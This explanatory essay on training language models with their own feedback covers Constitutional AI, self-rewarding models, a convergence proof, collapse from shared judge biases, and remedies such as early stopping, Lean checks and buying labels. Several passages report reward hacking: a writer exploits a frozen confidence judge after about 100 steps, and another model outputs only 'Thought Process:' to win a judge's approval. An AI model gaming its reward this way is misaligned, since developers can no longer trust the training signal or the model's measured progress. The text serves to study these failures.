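Voting only works when a program can compare the answers, which rules out essays, advice and most conversation. For these, developers can ask the model to judge answers instead. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises its own answers according to written principles, revises them, and learns to copy the revisions. In a second stage, a model uses similar principles to choose the better of two answers, and these choices provide the training signal for reinforcement learning. The model decides how the human-written principles apply to each answer.

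Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used the model being trained as its own judge, so that its answers and its judgments could improve together. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of how to score answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of five, three times. They trained the model with DPO, using the answer with the highest average score as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one. The updated model wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

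After the initial fine-tuning, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo in 9.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Two rounds of self-judging raised this to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Its scores for other people's answers also matched human rankings more closely. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. GPT-4 was the judge in AlpacaEval 2, so some of the gain could reflect preferences that language models share.

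The method also relied on human judgment at the start, because Yuan and colleagues used a scoring example only if it agreed with human rankings of the same answers. After that, human judgment played no part in choosing the training pairs.

A bias shared by writer and judge could then grow over successive rounds. Suppose the model writes the wrong answer, 398, with a probability of 0.60 and the correct one, 408, with a probability of 0.20, and its judge makes the same multiplication error. About 57% of groups of four answers would contain both, and each could produce a DPO pair that favours 398. Averaging three scores from the same judge would reduce its random errors but not this one. The next round would start with a writer that gives 398 more often and a judge that still approves of it.

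A judge's preferences about style may be more dangerous than its mistakes about particular facts, because a judge that favors a confident tone will reward it in answers on every subject. This is a coherent error in Wilson and colleagues' sense. Adding more judges helps less if they have similar preferences. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar errors that their verdicts were worth only about two independent votes.

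### What the convergence proof shows

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor starting model. Whether the result rules out feedback of this kind depends on how they define "poor" and "success".

In the proof, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. The "optimal" answer is simply the model's most likely one. A poor start means that the model spreads its probability too thinly, which the proof measures with a quantity called the policy condition number:

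κ = the average over all prompts of 1 / (probability of the most likely answer)

If the model gives 398 a probability of 0.60, this prompt contributes 1/0.60, or about 1.67, to the average. If training raises that probability to 0.99, the contribution falls to about 1.01, which counts as progress under the theorem. A rise in the probability of 408 would count as progress only if 408 were the model's most likely answer.

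The theorem limits how often the final model will lack confidence in its own favourite answer. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is proportional to:

(1 / √n) × [1 / √c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here n is the number of training examples in each round, T is the number of rounds, and κ₀ is the starting model's condition number. c is the lowest probability, across all prompts and rounds, that the model assigns to its most likely answer. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially as T grows, so the effect of a poor starting model fades with more rounds.

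The proof requires c to stay above zero and the favourite answer to keep a clear lead over the runner-up in every round. It also assumes that the model can reach the ideal result of each update. Because c includes the starting model, κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c. The term that disappears is therefore never larger than the term that remains, so further rounds can at most halve the bracketed expression.

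The result is similar to the one He and colleagues proved for votes, though the two papers describe it very differently. In both, repeated training makes the model more certain of what it already prefers. Fu and colleagues call this self-correction, but in the sense used here the training corrects the model only if its preferred answer is right, and entrenches the error if that answer is wrong.

### Judges under repeated training

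A judge that is accurate before training can become less reliable as the model's answers change. Gupta and Joshi report that a judge working without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. If the same holds during training, a judge would miss a larger share of errors as the model improves, unless the judge improves at least as quickly.

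Updating the judge along with the writer has had mixed results. One experiment rewarded a model for confidence in its own text. When researchers froze the model that measured confidence, the writer learned to exploit it after about 100 steps. When they updated the two together, training stayed stable for the run's 150 steps. But training with the same kind of reward collapsed in longer runs by other groups, so updating the judge may only delay the problem.

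He and colleagues got better results from a task in which checking is much easier than solving. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then judge whether its own expression was correct. Around step 200, its verdicts became less accurate as it began to exploit the judge, but they recovered, and its true accuracy on the task continued to rise. The untuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with one of two judge prompts but not with the other. A version that had already learned to follow instructions improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%.

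A judge can also fail when it is a separate model from the writer. One judge tended to approve answers that opened as if they were about to reason, and after training with it, the model produced only the phrase "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. With another judge, which gave only a yes or no, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers. A weakness in the judge that training can exploit is enough to cause these failures.

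None of these experiments isolates self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own writing when acting as a judge. Researchers could isolate it by training two copies of a model, one judged by the model itself and the other by an equally accurate model from a different family. If the self-judged copy's errors grew faster, the bias it shares with its judge would be the likely cause.

### Stopping early, checking with tools and buying labels

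The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. The model's own reward can't be used to decide when to stop, since it rises as accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues recommend testing the model during training on a small set of problems with known answers and keeping the version that scores best. This needs few labels and no change to the method, but it only limits the damage. On DAPO, even the best version fell well short of a model trained on true answers.

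Tools can break the loop by providing information that doesn't depend on the model's own answers. A calculator would show that 398 is wrong, however often it won the vote. For harder mathematics, Gupta and Joshi describe a method that rewards the answer that wins the vote only if it passes a check in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. On average across nine tests, this did about as well as training on true answers (35.4 versus 35.6 for one of the models). However, Lean checks only the formal statement, so a mistake in translating the original problem can still let a wrong answer through.

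Even an inaccurate tool can help if training does not rely on it completely. In another study from the survey, only 25–39% of the answers a tool approved were correct. Giving those answers extra weight in the vote still beat ordinary voting for every model and test the researchers tried. Discarding every answer the tool rejected made the results worse, presumably because this removed too many correct ones.

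Developers can also pay for true labels on some of the problems. Wang and colleagues choose these problems by estimating how much the true label would change the advantages in each group. Their score is the length of the difference between the two lists of advantages. For the groups of ten, it is 3.2 in group A and 6.3 in group B. The true label is worth more in group B because it would reverse every push. In group A, it would only cancel the update, which the developer can do without paying for a label by dropping the problem.

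Calculating this score requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues train two small networks. The first estimates whether each vote is right, using signals such as how much the attempts agree, how long they are, and the model's internal activity. Training keeps the votes that look most reliable. The second network predicts the score for the remaining problems, and the developer buys labels for those with the highest predicted scores and drops the others. The developer also uses these labels to train the two networks.

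The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for Qwen3 models of three sizes. For the second and third rows, the developer bought true labels for 20% of the problems.

| Training labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, plus true labels for random problems | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Reliable votes, plus true labels for selected problems | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
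| True labels for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

True labels for randomly chosen problems barely helped, because most of the wrong votes remained and still caused a collapse. The selective method closed 55% to 88% of the gap between training on votes and training on true labels, depending on the model. Much of the benefit came from dropping doubtful votes. When Wang and colleagues trained models on the randomly chosen true labels alone, the models did better than when they trained on both those labels and the votes.

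These results also suggest that early stopping isn't enough. The method's stated aim is to produce the best version at any point in a run. If the table reports the best version for every method, the voting results already reflect stopping at the ideal moment, and they are still worse than the results from obtaining a few well-chosen labels.
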